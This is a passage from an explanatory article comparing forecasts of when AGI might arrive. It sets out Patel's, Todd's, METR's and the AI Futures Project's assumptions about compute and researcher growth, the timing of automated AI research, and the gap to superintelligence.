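Patel describes a much sharper decline ("craters") than Todd does ("slow more gradually"). In Nesov's version, compute growth, measured in orders of magnitude, falls to about a quarter of its earlier rate. In Todd's 2026 estimates, overall progress runs at between 29% and 67% of the present pace.

Compute growth slows more gradually in the AI Futures Project's path. In METR's approximation, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, and the yearly multiple then declines linearly to 1.25 in 2058. Measured in OOMs, growth doesn't fall to half its earlier rate until the mid-2040s. Growth in the number of human researchers slows much more abruptly. The number doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, a sevenfold drop in growth measured in OOMs. A forecast that uses these inputs therefore depends on whether compute or the number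 of researchers limits research.

With an uneven spread, the probability of AGI could fall more or less than growth does.

#### Whether AI research is automated in time

This disagreement can override the other two. In the 12-OOM example with Todd's 2025 rates, about 7.2 OOMs remain at the start of 2030. Developers would need 21 or 41 years to cover them at the slower rates, but under eight years if automated research kept progress at 0.95 OOMs a year. In the 20-OOM example, even odds would come in mid-2035 with automated research, instead of late 2044 or late 2059 at the slower rates.

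The AI has to become good enough while the inputs are still growing quickly, or soon after, so it again matters when that growth ends. In the AI Futures Project's first update of 2026, Kokotajlo gave mid-2028 as his median date for the automated coder. That implies little better than even odds that it arrives before a slowdown starting in 2028 or 2029, and better odds if growth lasts until 2032.

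METR's simpler model suggests that a slowdown may not prevent this. Even with the decline in compute growth and the drop in hiring included, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is 2032. Each step of automation frees people to work on what AI can't yet do, which makes up for slower hiring. The model's author, Thomas Kwa, thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress is deliberately slowed or "hits a wall".

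Kwa uses "wall" to mean three things happening together: compute and staff grow more slowly from about 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and AI companies find nothing new that is worth spending their resources on. Patel's 2025 argument depends only on slower compute growth and a shortage of easy discoveries. Todd's view is closer to Kwa's, since Todd notes that a new driver of progress, such as reasoning models, has appeared every year or two, and expects at least one more by 2030.

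Kwa's result deserves some caution because he spent about 15 hours on the model and most of its parameters are educated guesses. He also says it probably can't be checked against the past, because AI did so little research before 2025. However, some of his assumptions are deliberately conservative. In his model, AI never automates all of the work, and the tasks left to people always slow down the rest. The median moves beyond 2036 only if he assumes both that each step of automation needs unusually large gains in capability and that software improvements get harder quickly.

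Forecasters also disagree about how much time would pass between the automation of AI research and AGI. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would within three. Kokotajlo suspects that the gap would be shorter if the breakthrough came late. He wrote for the AI Futures Project that companies would by then have accumulated enormous amounts of compute, and that the first methods to work would probably use it inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement.
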